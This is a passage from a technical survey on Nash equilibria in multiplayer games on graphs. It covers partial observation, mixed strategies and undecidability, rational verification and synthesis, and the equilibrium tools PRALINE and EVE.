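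Alternating bisimulation, which was designed for games, does not solve the problem, because the same two games are a counterexample. The problem also affects stronger notions, such as subgame-perfect equilibria, and Strategy Logic, which adds "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" to temporal logic. Strategy Logic formulas can express that an equilibrium exists, so they can distinguish bisimilar games when strategies are based on states, but not when strategies are based on moves or facts.

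Two players are safe as long as their goals depend only on the facts that hold along the play. If goals can mention actions, Gutierrez and colleagues give a counterexample with two players. Player 1 first chooses $a$, $b$ or $c$, and $a$ makes player 2 win. After $b$ or $c$, player 1 chooses a side of a coin, and player 2 guesses it on a white or a black card. Player 1 wins if the guess is wrong and the card is white after $b$ or black after $c$. Player 2 wins if the guess is right. If $b$ and $c$ lead to different states, player 2 can always use the harmless colour, so $a$ is an equilibrium choice. If they lead to the same state, she cannot tell which colour is harmless, and there is no equilibrium. (The cards are a paraphrase; in the original, player 2 simply has four actions.)

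State-based strategies also lose no information about the players' actions in iterated Boolean games. In every round, each player sets the values of her own variables, and the next state contains all these values.

### Players who pass on what they see

Bouyer and Thomasset study games in which players may see some actions and not others. All players see the states, and a directed graph determines who sees whose actions. An edge from $A$ to $B$ means that $B$ sees $A$'s actions and the messages $A$ attaches to them. A graph without edges gives the original suspect game, and a graph with all possible edges makes every action visible.

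The messages can be arbitrary strings of bits, but the players need only a simple protocol in which whoever sees a deviation names the deviator and everyone else passes the name on.

In their example, the play alternates forever between two states, and players 2, 3 and 4 can each divert it in every lap. Diverting it once gains a player nothing, but diverting it forever raises her payoff from 1 to 2. Players 0 and 1 can stop this by jointly sending the play to a state that is bad for the deviator, if they both know who she is. In one of the graphs, player 0 sees player 4's actions, and player 4 sees player 3's. If player 3 deviates, player 4 tells player 0, who tells player 1. Nobody sees player 2's actions, but if the play is diverted and no report arrives after enough time, she must be the deviator.

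The punishers can wait here, but in other games the play may soon reach a part of the graph where punishment is impossible. Bouyer and Thomasset therefore add explicit messages. In earlier work on repeated games played on a fixed table, players communicated the deviator's identity through a prearranged sequence of actions, which takes several rounds.

Bouyer and Thomasset again use a game between Eve and Adam to find equilibria. This game records what each player knows about the deviator, instead of a single set of suspects. The original game has an equilibrium with given payoffs exactly when Eve has a winning strategy for those payoffs.

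### When the state is hidden too

Suppose the three radio devices can only hear whether the channel was in use. Then a player who sends does not know whether her message got through. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* models this with a signal that all players see, which depends on the move and the next state. Each player remembers the signals and her own actions.

If Eve proposes that player 1 send and the others wait, the next state could be:

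| Signal | Nobody deviated | Player 1 deviated | Player 2 deviated | Player 3 deviated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *busy* | *sent1* | impossible | *clash* | *clash* |
| *silent* | impossible | *quiet* | impossible | impossible |

Player 2 can therefore jam player 1's message without anyone noticing. If the players could see the states, they would notice the deviation when the game reached *clash*.

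A set of suspects no longer contains enough information. The *epistemic game* instead records, for each player, the set of states where the play could be if she has deviated. It also records the state where the play is if nobody has, unless the signals rule this out. The suspects are the players whose sets are not empty. Each round works as follows:

1. Eve proposes a move for every *situation* $(v,B)$, where $v$ is a possible state and $B$ is the deviator, or $\bot$ if there is none.
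2. Adam picks a signal that these moves can produce with at most one deviator.
3. For each possible deviator separately, the game computes the states that are compatible with the signal.

Eve's proposals must respect what the players know. If $M(v,B)(A)$ is the action she proposes for player $A$ in the situation $(v,B)$, then

$$M(v,B)(A)=M(w,C)(A)\quad\text{for every player }A\notin\{B,C\}.$$

After *busy*, for example, player 1 has to act the same way whether player 2, player 3 or nobody deviated. Player 2 has to act the same way whether player 3 or nobody deviated.

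The game has an equilibrium with payoffs $p$ exactly when Eve has a strategy such that the play without deviations gives $p$ and no deviator $A$ gets more than $p_A$. If the signal is the state itself, every non-empty set contains just the current state, and the epistemic game becomes the suspect game.

This game can be exponentially large. With the three devices, there are $6\cdot 2^{15}=196{,}608$ ways to choose a set of states for each player and at most one state for the case where no player deviates. The suspect game has only 40 pairs of a state and a set of suspects.

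To turn this into an algorithm, the paper assumes that payoffs are *publicly visible*, meaning that the sequence of signals determines them. In the devices example, "the channel is in use infinitely often" is publicly visible, but "player 1 gets through infinitely often" is not, because even player 1 may not know whether she has achieved it. Under this assumption, each player gets the same result in all plays that Eve and Adam cannot tell apart, so Eve's goal takes the same form as in the suspect game. The constrained existence problem is then decidable for ω-regular goals and for long-run averages.

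### Where decidability ends

The paper also shows that relaxing these assumptions in either of two ways makes the problem undecidable. One is to give the players different signals. No algorithm can decide whether two players with different partial views of a game can cooperate to reach a target against a third. If the two want to reach the target and the third wants to stop them, they can force a win exactly when there is an equilibrium in which both win. Whether such an equilibrium exists is therefore undecidable. Adding a round of matching pennies extends this result to the existence of any equilibrium, still with three players and even if everyone can tell from the signals who wins.

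The other is to keep a public signal but let a player's payoff also depend on her own actions. Constrained existence is then undecidable for long-run averages, even with two players. The proof starts from a game in which a blind player tries to force a positive average against an opponent. In the new game, player 1 plays the blind player's role but always gets 0, while player 2 plays the opponent's role and gets the negative of the average. He must also copy each of player 1's actions or get the worst payoff. His own actions therefore record the whole path, so he knows his payoff even though the signals reveal nothing. An equilibrium in which he gets a negative payoff exists exactly when the blind player can force a positive average.

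Players with different views are easier to handle if we can order them so that each sees at least as much as the next. For such *hierarchical* observations, *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) shows that the existence of an equilibrium is decidable for any number of players with goals in linear temporal logic. The method expresses existence as a formula instead of building a game that tracks suspects. According to *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, hierarchy does not help with long-run averages, because a hierarchy only makes sense for them if payoffs can depend on private information.

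Partial observation also makes some problems undecidable when all players have to follow the same policy, as identical devices running the same program would. Bouyer, Markey and Vester (2014) prove several such results in *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation*. One is that no algorithm can decide whether there is a single policy that forms an equilibrium for every number of players.

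The exact complexity of finding symmetric equilibria with goals in linear temporal logic is known when policies have no memory or a fixed amount of it. For a given number of players, there are only finitely many such policies, so an algorithm can try each one and check whether a player would gain by abandoning it. The algorithm does not need to track suspects, because the policy already fixes how the other players respond.

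Symmetry can also rule out equilibria in which both players win. On the channel with two devices, both players can win by taking turns. But if they start in the same situation and follow the same pure policy, they always send or wait together, so neither ever gets a message through.

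## Does randomisation help?

If players may choose their moves at random, matching pennies has an equilibrium, and so does every other game that ends after a fixed number of rounds. Games that can go on forever may still have none, and no algorithm can decide whether a given three-player game of this kind has one.

A mixed strategy assigns to every history a probability for each of the player's available actions. The players draw their actions independently, and a single profile can produce many different plays. Each player wants to maximise her probability of winning, and a profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise this probability by changing only her own strategy.

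Suppose both players in matching pennies toss fair coins. Each player wins with probability 1/2 whatever she does, so neither can gain by changing strategy. There is no other equilibrium. If player 2 showed heads more often than tails, for example, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would then switch to tails. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) also considers coins with $k$ sides. Both players again choose uniformly, and player 1 wins with probability $1/k$.

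Nash proved in 1950 that every one-round game with finitely many players and actions has a mixed equilibrium. If a game has a fixed number of rounds, we can apply his theorem to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on. The seven-state game without a pure equilibrium therefore has a mixed one. In it, C tosses a coin at *fork*, A and B both pick 1 at *meet*, and C and D toss coins at *start*. C and D each win with probability 1/2, and A and B each with probability 1/4.

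Randomisation also helps in the version of matching pennies where equal coins lead back to *start* and player 2 wins once the coins differ. If she tosses a fair coin in every round, she wins with probability 1 whatever player 1 does.

### Hide or run

In the next game, randomisation is not enough. A runner is hiding beside a road and wants to get home. Her opponent has one snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the opponent throws or waits:

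| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | *home* | *road* |
| Runner runs | *hit* | *road*, then *home* |

If the opponent throws while the runner hides, the snowball is gone and she can walk home. If she hides and the opponent waits, they play another round. If she runs while the opponent waits, she crosses the road and gets home. The runner wins if the play reaches *home*, and the opponent wins if it never does.

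The runner can win with probability as close to 1 as she likes. Suppose she runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the opponent throws in some round, he hits her with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If he never throws, she eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, she therefore wins at least 99% of the time.

But no strategy guarantees her a win with probability exactly 1. If she runs with positive probability in some round, the opponent can wait until the first such round and throw, which hits her with the probability $p > 0$ that she runs in that round. If there is no such round, he can wait forever, and she never gets home.

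The game therefore has no equilibrium. Let $q$ be the runner's probability of winning under some profile. If $q<1$, she can improve by running in every round with a fixed positive probability smaller than $1-q$. If $q=1$, the opponent can improve by the argument above. The non-existence also follows from a general rule that Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) recall in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*. When one player wants to reach a target and the other wants to prevent it, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal, and here the runner has no optimal strategy.

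Nash's theorem does not extend to this game because the runner's probability of winning is discontinuous at $\varepsilon=0$. Against an opponent who always waits, she wins with probability 1 for every $\varepsilon>0$ but with probability 0 for $\varepsilon=0$. The usual existence proof needs best replies to vary continuously. Bouyer, Markey and Stan point out in the slides for *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) that this continuity depends on the play ending.

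The example also depends on who wins if the play never ends. If the opponent's goal is to reach *hit* instead of to avoid *home*, there is an equilibrium in which the runner always hides and the opponent always throws, because he can't hit her while she hides. Two earlier papers mistakenly used a version of hide-or-run with this property as an example without an equilibrium, and Bouyer and colleagues corrected the mistake in 2014.

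### Which equilibria are guaranteed?

Secchi and Sudderth proved that a mixed equilibrium always exists if every player has a safety goal, even when players move simultaneously and some transitions are random. In their equilibria, the players only need to remember who has already lost, which takes one bit per player.

Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, show that some memory is necessary. A stationary strategy may randomise but depends only on the current state. In their game, two players take turns, and each either tries to quit or continues:

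| Action | Both win | Both lose | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 tries to quit | 1/2 | 1/4 | the game goes on |
| Player 2 tries to quit | 1/4 | 1/2 | the game goes on |

If player 2 continues, she loses with probability 1/4, but the game goes on for player 1. If the game never ends, player 1 wins and player 2 loses with probability 1.

The game has no stationary equilibrium. If player 2 never tried to quit, player 1 would never try either, since he wins for certain if neither player tries. But player 2 would then lose for certain, so she would do better to try. If player 2 did try with positive probability, the game would end with probability 1, and player 1 would always try to quit because that gives him better odds. Player 2 would then do better not to try.

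With memory, player 1 can always try to quit, while player 2 continues until she has lost and tries to quit from then on. She no longer has anything to lose, and player 1 has no reason to prolong the game. Player 1 wins with probability 43/65 and player 2 with probability 8/13.

For other goals, there may be only an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which no player can raise her probability of winning by more than $\varepsilon$. Hide-or-run has one for every $\varepsilon>0$, in which the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round and the opponent can do anything. Vieille proved that every two-player game with long-run average payoffs has $\varepsilon$-equilibria, and this result covers reachability and safety goals. Chatterjee proved the same for two-player games with Büchi goals.

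These equilibria may need memory too, because stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibria do not always exist for reachability goals. Hansen and Raskin point to older counterexamples, one with three players and one with two, that can be turned into games with reachability goals. The 2004 paper by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski is often cited for the claim that stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibria always exist for these goals, and Alluwaym and colleagues repeat it.

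Even when stationary strategies are enough, they may need extremely small probabilities. In Purgatory (hide-or-run is the case $m=2$, $N=1$), a prisoner has to guess a number between 1 and $m$ correctly $N$ times in a row. She loses if she guesses too high and starts again if she guesses too low. To win with probability close to 1, she needs probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in $N$. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if all players have safety goals, exponentially small probabilities are enough for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

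Turn-based games without random transitions have pure equilibria for all ω-regular goals, but randomisation can remove the need for memory. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria exist when every player has a reachability, safety, Büchi or co-Büchi goal, and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. The same strategies form an equilibrium from every state and are subgame-perfect.

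In the earlier example with six players passing a token around a circle, each player can choose a neighbour by tossing a coin. The token then leaves every neighbourhood with probability 1, and no player can keep it in hers by acting alone. The general algorithm uses the same idea in parts of the graph that the play cannot leave. If a player would lose there under random play but could win by changing her own strategy, the algorithm first fixes a winning strategy for her. It then works backwards through the rest of the graph.

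This does not work for all Muller goals. In another of their examples, players 1 and 2 alternately choose between two options forever. If each sticks to one option, one of them wins, as in matching pennies. If only one player varies her choices, she loses, and if both do, both lose. No stationary profile is an equilibrium, because a losing player can always win by sticking to the right option.

### Counters hidden in probabilities

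The constrained existence problem is decidable for all the standard objectives if strategies are pure. But Bouyer and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm can decide whether a three-player concurrent game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. This is true even if the transitions are deterministic and each player only wants to reach one of certain terminal states, which the play never leaves.

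The proof again simulates a program with two counters, but it stores their values in the players' expected payoffs. If the counters are $c_1$ and $c_2$, let

$$x=\frac{1}{2^{c_1}\,3^{c_2}}.$$

In the first version of the game, player 0 gets at most 1, and players 1 and 2 get $4+x$ and $4-x$. The game consists of blocks that change or test $x$:

- A rescaling block has a suitable equilibrium with value $kx$ at its entrance exactly when the next block has one with value $x$. With $k=2$, passing through the block halves the value, which adds 1 to the first counter.
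- A testing block has a suitable equilibrium only if two values are equal. To test whether $c_1=0$, it compares $x$ with a block whose possible values are $1/3^n$.

Players 1 and 2 can stop the game at certain points, which leaves player 0 with nothing. To get her maximum payoff of 1, player 0 must choose exactly the probabilities that keep both of them from stopping. An equilibrium in which she gets 1 exists if and only if the program can run forever.

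Bouyer and colleagues replace the payoffs with wins and losses, using the fact that the payoffs of players 1 and 2 always add up to 8. Where player 1's payoff would be $y$, both players choose a number from 0 to 7, and player 1 wins if the difference modulo 8 is less than $y$. If both choose uniformly, player 1 wins with probability $y/8$.

Adding hide-or-run then removes the constraint. Player 0 first chooses whether to enter the simulation or to play hide-or-run as the runner. In an equilibrium, she cannot choose hide-or-run with positive probability, because that game has no equilibrium. If she won the simulation with probability less than 1, she could do better by switching to hide-or-run. So the combined game has an equilibrium exactly when the simulation has one in which she wins with probability 1.

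Bouyer and colleagues state this result for terminal rewards that may be negative. It also holds for Büchi goals, since we can express the opponent's goal in hide-or-run as visiting *road* or *hit* infinitely often. Allowing mixed strategies thus turns a polynomial-time problem into an undecidable one. For safety goals, an equilibrium always exists, but it is undecidable whether a three-player game has one in which player 0 loses with probability 1.

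Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, had already proved that the existence of a mixed equilibrium is undecidable for concurrent games with terminal rewards, and that the constrained problem is undecidable for turn-based games. Their proofs need 14 players. For turn-based games where all terminal rewards are 0 or 1, Bouyer and colleagues note that one can decide in polynomial time whether player 0 can win with probability 1 in an equilibrium.

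### What happens to the suspects?

The suspect game cannot handle mixed profiles, because a player can deviate without ever producing an unexpected state. For example, if a player is supposed to choose her actions by tossing a fair coin, even a long run of heads does not prove that her coin is biased.

Pure equilibria, including those found with the suspect game, remain equilibria when players may randomise. If one player randomises while the others use pure strategies, she could have produced every possible resulting play with a pure strategy. A player who loses in a pure equilibrium also loses all of these plays, so her probability of winning remains 0. If the answer is "no", there is no pure equilibrium, but a randomised one may still exist.

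### Making the problem decidable again

If players may use only stationary strategies, an algorithm can treat each probability as an unknown real number and write the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities. For turn-based games with random transitions and terminal rewards, the constrained problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.

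Solutions may need irrational probabilities in games with four players. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) therefore study an approximate version of the problem in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*. An algorithm for this version must answer "yes" if an exact stationary equilibrium satisfies the constraints, and "no" if not even an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium satisfies them up to an error of $\varepsilon$. In all other cases, it may give either answer. This approximate problem is NP-hard and belongs to $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{NP}}$.

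Henzinger and Thejaswini allow strategies with memory but require the game to be stopping, meaning that the play reaches a terminal state with probability 1 whatever the players do. Hide-or-run is not stopping, because the players can hide and wait forever. The exact constrained problem remains undecidable for stopping games, but the approximate version can be solved in at most exponential time and is PSPACE-hard even for turn-based games.

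The algorithm works because late rounds have little effect on the players' expected payoffs. If a stopping game has $N$ non-terminal states and every possible transition has probability at least $p$, then the play ends within $N$ rounds with probability at least $p^N$. With $N=3$ and $p=1/2$, the probability that the play lasts more than 105 rounds is below 1%. The players can therefore switch to stationary strategies after enough rounds without changing their payoffs much.

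The algorithm then needs only two numbers for each player, her expected payoff and the best payoff she could get by deviating. It computes the possible combinations of these numbers backwards, one round of the game at a time, and rounds them to a fine grid. The undecidability proofs rely on arbitrarily small differences in payoffs, which this rounding discards.

Another approach, from a 2016 paper by Bouyer and colleagues, counts a deviation as profitable only if every strategy within distance $\varepsilon$ of it is also an improvement. Under this definition, concurrent games with terminal rewards always have a stationary equilibrium, computable in polynomial space. In hide-or-run, one such equilibrium has the opponent always throw while the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$. The runner would gain by always hiding, but the change is too small to count.

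Players may also care about risk. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, first consider the entropic risk measure, which assigns to a random payoff $X$ the value

$$-\frac{1}{\rho}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho X}\big].$$

A player with positive $\rho$ is cautious, and one with negative $\rho$ likes risk. For example, a lottery that pays 40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing has an expected payoff of 1, but it is worth about 0.025 to a player with $\rho=1$ and about 36.3 to one with $\rho=-1$. The constrained problem is still undecidable for this measure, but Brice shows that it is decidable for stationary strategies.

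The problem also becomes decidable if players are extreme pessimists or extreme optimists. An extreme pessimist considers only the worst payoff that has positive probability, and an extreme optimist only the best. In matching pennies with fair coins, two pessimists both expect to lose and two optimists both expect to win, and no player can do better by deviating.

Brice and colleagues prove that the constrained problem for such players is NP-complete in turn-based games with random transitions and terminal rewards, and P-complete if all players are optimists. There is no limit on the number of players or their memory. Henzinger and Thejaswini extend the NP-completeness result to stopping concurrent games.

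In the proof, the players remember the set of players whose promised best or worst payoff must still occur on the current branch of the play. There could be exponentially many such sets, but the number grows quickly only if many pessimists randomise at the same state. In that case the transition table is already large, as it is when a deviation leaves many suspects.

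## How are the algorithms used to check and design systems?

Ordinary model checking decides whether a property holds in every run of a system. For a system with several autonomous parts, this can be too strict, because some runs happen only if a part acts against its own goal. Rational verification therefore checks only the runs that can result from a Nash equilibrium. In rational synthesis, we design one part of the system and assume that the others play an equilibrium. Both problems involve searching for equilibria that satisfy given constraints.

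### Checking the equilibria of a system

In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) consider whether some equilibrium outcome satisfies a property $\varphi$ (E-Nash) and whether all of them do (A-Nash). A-Nash for $\varphi$ is the complement of E-Nash for "not $\varphi$".

If $\varphi$ is only about who wins, E-Nash is a constrained existence problem. But $\varphi$ may be a property that no player cares about, such as "two robots never occupy the same cell". We can still reduce E-Nash to deciding whether a game has any Nash equilibrium by adding two players, who each choose a bit in the first round. The first wins if $\varphi$ holds or the bits are equal, and the second wins if $\varphi$ holds or the bits differ.

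If $\varphi$ holds, both win. If it fails, one of them loses, but she could have won by choosing the other bit, because either the others would react and make $\varphi$ true, or the comparison of the bits would favour her. So the new game has an equilibrium exactly when the old one has an equilibrium that satisfies $\varphi$. This version of matching pennies can even force a player to lose, since $\varphi$ can be the negation of her goal.

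### Designing one component

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the design problem, in which the environment consists of agents with goals of their own. Classical synthesis looks for a system that meets its specification in every environment, as if the environment were hostile. Rational synthesis outputs a system and a strategy for each agent. If all agents follow these strategies, the specification holds, and no agent gains by deviating alone.

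This is the cooperative form, because we suggest an equilibrium and trust the agents to follow it. In the non-cooperative form, the agents may choose any equilibrium among themselves. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2018), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis for Concurrent Games*, define both forms with *0-fixed equilibria*, in which agent 0 is the system and only the other agents must have no reason to deviate:

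- Cooperative: is there a 0-fixed equilibrium in which the system wins?
- Non-cooperative: does the system have a strategy with which it wins in every 0-fixed equilibrium?

Suppose we design device 1 on the radio channel with two devices, and each device's goal is to get through infinitely often. The cooperative problem is easy, since the devices can take turns. But if device 1 sends in odd slots and waits in even ones, device 2 can send in every slot. It then gets through in the even slots and jams the odd ones, so it wins and device 1 loses. If device 1 always sends, device 2 loses whatever it does, so jamming every slot is one of its best responses, and device 1 then loses too.

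A better rule for device 1 is to wait in the slot right after *sent1* and send in all others. Device 2 can then get through only right after device 1 has. Device 2 can win by waiting whenever device 1 sends, so it wins in every 0-fixed equilibrium. Device 1 must then win too, so this rule solves the non-cooperative problem.

To check an existing system design, we decide whether the specification holds in every equilibrium of the other agents. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) treats this as verifying a controller in a rational environment.

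### What synthesis costs

The cooperative problem is the constrained existence problem with the constraint that the system wins, because a winner has no reason to deviate. The non-cooperative problem is harder. Condurache and colleagues give these bounds for concurrent games in which the agents see each other's actions:

| Goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of agents |
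|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME | in PSPACE |

For Streett goals, they state that the cooperative problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. It is NP-complete by the earlier argument for visible actions.

The algorithm for the non-cooperative problem uses a game between a Constructor and a Spoiler. The Constructor chooses the system's actions, and the Spoiler chooses everyone else's. If the system loses, the Constructor must have pointed out a moment when some losing agent could have switched to an action that would let her win. The Spoiler can test this claim by letting the agent switch. From then on, the Constructor chooses that agent's actions and has to make her win. This reverses the roles of Eve and Adam in the suspect game.

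A position records which agents are carrying out a claimed deviation and which have declined one. These sets change only a few times. For the first four kinds of goals, the game can stop at the first repeated position, so its plays have polynomial length, and the game can be solved with polynomial memory.

The construction can give the wrong answer, however, because it accepts a deviation only if the agent can then win whatever the others do. An equilibrium must also withstand deviations that win only against the others' chosen strategies. Suppose agent 1 can stop, in which case she and the system lose, or continue to a round of matching pennies with agent 2. Agent 1 and the system win if the coins match, and agent 2 always wins. Whichever coin agent 2 plans to play, agent 1 can win by continuing and matching it, so she and the system win in every equilibrium and the correct answer is "yes".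 But agent 1 cannot force a win at matching pennies, so the Constructor cannot defend her deviation from stopping to continuing, and the algorithm answers "no".

We can close this gap by letting the Constructor plan the deviating agent's reply to every combination of the others' actions. Such a plan is no larger than the transition table, so the PSPACE and EXPTIME bounds still hold. The bounds for a fixed number of agents need a new argument, because there may be exponentially many plans. The gap does not arise if at most one agent besides the system has a choice at each state, since the remaining game is then turn-based and determined.

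The definition itself also has a weakness. As with the earlier questions about all equilibria, the condition holds vacuously if the system leads the other agents into a game without an equilibrium. Condurache and colleagues suggest requiring that at least one equilibrium exist. Brice instead requires the specification to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, meaning that the agents' potential gain from deviating is as small as the game allows. He develops this idea for subgame-perfect equilibria in turn-based games with long-run average payoffs, where checking a given strategy this way is $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$-complete.

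### Goals in temporal logic

Engineers usually write specifications as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). Its operators include $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", so $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{sent1}$ means that player 1 gets through infinitely often. To use the algorithms for games on graphs, we turn each formula into a deterministic parity automaton and then take the product of these automata with the game.

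The translation has two steps, each of which can cause exponential growth. A formula of length $\ell$ becomes a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with up to about $2^{\ell}$ states. Making it deterministic can lead to about $2^{2^{\ell}}$ states and $2^{\ell}$ priorities. Even a simple algorithm that takes time $N^d$ for a parity game with $N$ positions and $d$ priorities is then still doubly exponential, because

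$$\big(2^{2^{\ell}}\big)^{2^{\ell}}=2^{2^{2\ell}}.$$

Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) recall in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete when the goals are in LTL, even with two players, whereas ordinary model checking of an LTL formula takes only polynomial space.

Fisman and colleagues already had a doubly exponential algorithm, which uses an extension of Strategy Logic. In this logic, we can write directly that some equilibrium satisfies $\varphi$. If $\gamma_i$ is the goal of player $i$, the formula is

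$$\exists\sigma_1\dots\exists\sigma_n\Big(\varphi(\sigma)\land\bigwedge_i\forall\tau_i\big(\gamma_i(\sigma[i\mapsto\tau_i])\rightarrow\gamma_i(\sigma)\big)\Big).$$

Under the second part, player $i$ already wins if she can win by switching to $\tau_i$. In *Rational Synthesis*, Bozianu, Filiot and colleagues (2016) give the same kind of formula for 0-fixed equilibria. This formula switches once from "there is" to "for all", and Bouyer and colleagues note that model checking formulas with one such switch is complete for doubly exponential time.

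Non-cooperative synthesis needs a second switch between the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". There must be a strategy for the system such that, for all strategies of the others, the system wins or there is a profitable deviation. Condurache and colleagues say this approach takes doubly exponential time here too, but the usual method adds another exponential for the extra switch, and later work gives only a triply exponential bound.

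Strategy Logic is convenient because one algorithm handles many questions. But that algorithm processes a Büchi goal like any other formula, so it does not use the polynomial-time algorithm for Büchi goals.

### Goals that a finite run can settle

Some goals can be met in a finite part of the play, such as "player 1 gets three messages through before the first clash". Rajasekaran and Vardi (2021), in *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games*, represent each goal by a deterministic automaton on finite words. A player wins as soon as her automaton accepts the play so far. The players can choose any of their actions in every round, and the state is the combination of actions they chose last, so everyone sees who deviates.

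For a given set $W$ of winners, the algorithm has two parts:

1. For each player $j$ outside $W$, solve a safety game in which the others try to keep $j$'s automaton from ever accepting. This game only needs to track the state of that one automaton.
2. Build a Büchi automaton that reads a candidate play and runs all the goal automata in parallel. It accepts if everyone in $W$ wins, nobody else does, and no loser can ever switch to an action after which the others could not stop her. Then search for a lasso that it accepts.

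The Büchi automaton can be exponentially large, but the algorithm can search it one step at a time without storing it, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, by a reduction from the same finite-automata problem used in the hardness proof for automaton goals. Earlier work on these goals used Rabin automata, which are more complicated. The PSPACE bound does not cover translating temporal formulas into automata.

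*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies games that have reachability goals and end after a given number of rounds. Both the transitions and the players' actions may be random. Such games always have an equilibrium, so the problem is to check whether a given strategy profile is one. The input gives the number of rounds in binary, so the length of the game can be exponential in the size of the input.

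Although subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stronger notion than Nash equilibrium, it is easier to check. The problem is in PSPACE for subgame-perfect equilibria but EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria. For a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an algorithm only needs to check after every history that no player gains by changing one action and then returning to the profile, and it can do these checks in parallel. For a Nash equilibrium, the profile may prescribe poor actions after a deviation, so a deviator may need to change many actions at once. To find her best reply, the algorithm works backwards from the last round, one round at a time.

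### Short descriptions of large games

Bouyer and colleagues also consider a compact format for the transitions. Each state has a list of pairs, each consisting of a formula about the players' actions and a next state, and the first true formula determines the next state. For the radio channel with 30 devices, the full table has about 34 billion entries. In the compact format, each state needs one formula for "nobody sends", one for "only device $i$ sends" for each $i$, and a last one that is always true and leads to *clash*. The lists for all 32 states contain only about 30,000 conditions of the form "device $i$ sends" or "device $i$ waits".

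With this format, constrained existence is PSPACE-hard not only for reachability and safety goals, as mentioned earlier, but also for Büchi goals. The proof uses the sets of suspects, of which there can now be exponentially many, as memory. It starts from formulas such as "for all $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that all clauses are true". The game has two players, $A_k$ and $B_k$, for each variable $x_k$:

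- If the play sets $x_k$ to true, $B_k$ could not have caused this step and is no longer a suspect.
- If the play sets $x_k$ to false, $A_k$ is no longer a suspect.

The value of every variable can thus be read from the remaining suspects. Adam then picks a clause, and Eve names one of its literals. If she names $x_k$, her choice can be tested by giving $B_k$ a chance to win. This helps Adam only if $B_k$ is still a suspect, which means $x_k$ is false. If she names $\neg x_k$, the test is the same with $A_k$ in place of $B_k$.

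The constrained problem is easier for Büchi and reachability goals than for Muller goals when the transitions are given as an explicit table. But it is PSPACE-hard for all three in the compact format, so the difficulty of decoding the transitions hides the differences between the goals.

But explicit tables can also obscure how much computation is needed, because their size may be exponential in the number of players. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) therefore fix a number $b$ and let at most $b$ players have a choice at each state. If every player has two actions, each state then has at most $2^b$ moves, however many players there are.

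### PRALINE and EVE

In 2013, Brenguier presented *PRALINE*, a tool from the French laboratory LSV that computes pure equilibria from an explicit description of a concurrent game. Every state has an integer payoff for each player, and a player's result is the largest payoff that she receives infinitely often. This gives each player the "maximise" order on several Büchi goals, one for each payoff level, so PRALINE can use the polynomial-time algorithm that splits the game into components. If the only payoffs are 0 and 1, each player has an ordinary Büchi goal.

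Gutierrez and colleagues introduced EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, in 2018. It takes a program in the Simple Reactive Modules Language, in which each player controls some variables and rules list the ways she can update them. Each player has an LTL goal. EVE can decide whether an equilibrium exists, solve the E-Nash and A-Nash problems, and construct the players' strategies.

EVE translates the goals into parity automata and forms the product. For each player, it then solves a parity game to find the states from which the other players can make her lose. One game per player is enough because strategies in EVE may depend on past actions, so the players always know who deviated. Finally, for each possible set of winners, EVE keeps only the part of the graph where the others can punish each loser, and searches it for a play that the chosen players win.

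Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE and with MCMAS, a model checker for Strategy Logic, on two protocols. In the gossip protocol, servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each wants to exchange updates infinitely often. In the voting protocol, processes vote on who may access a data item. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours on a desktop computer:

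| Protocol | Players | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 | 5,156 | over 7,200 |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| Voting | 5 | 6 | 112 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,729 |
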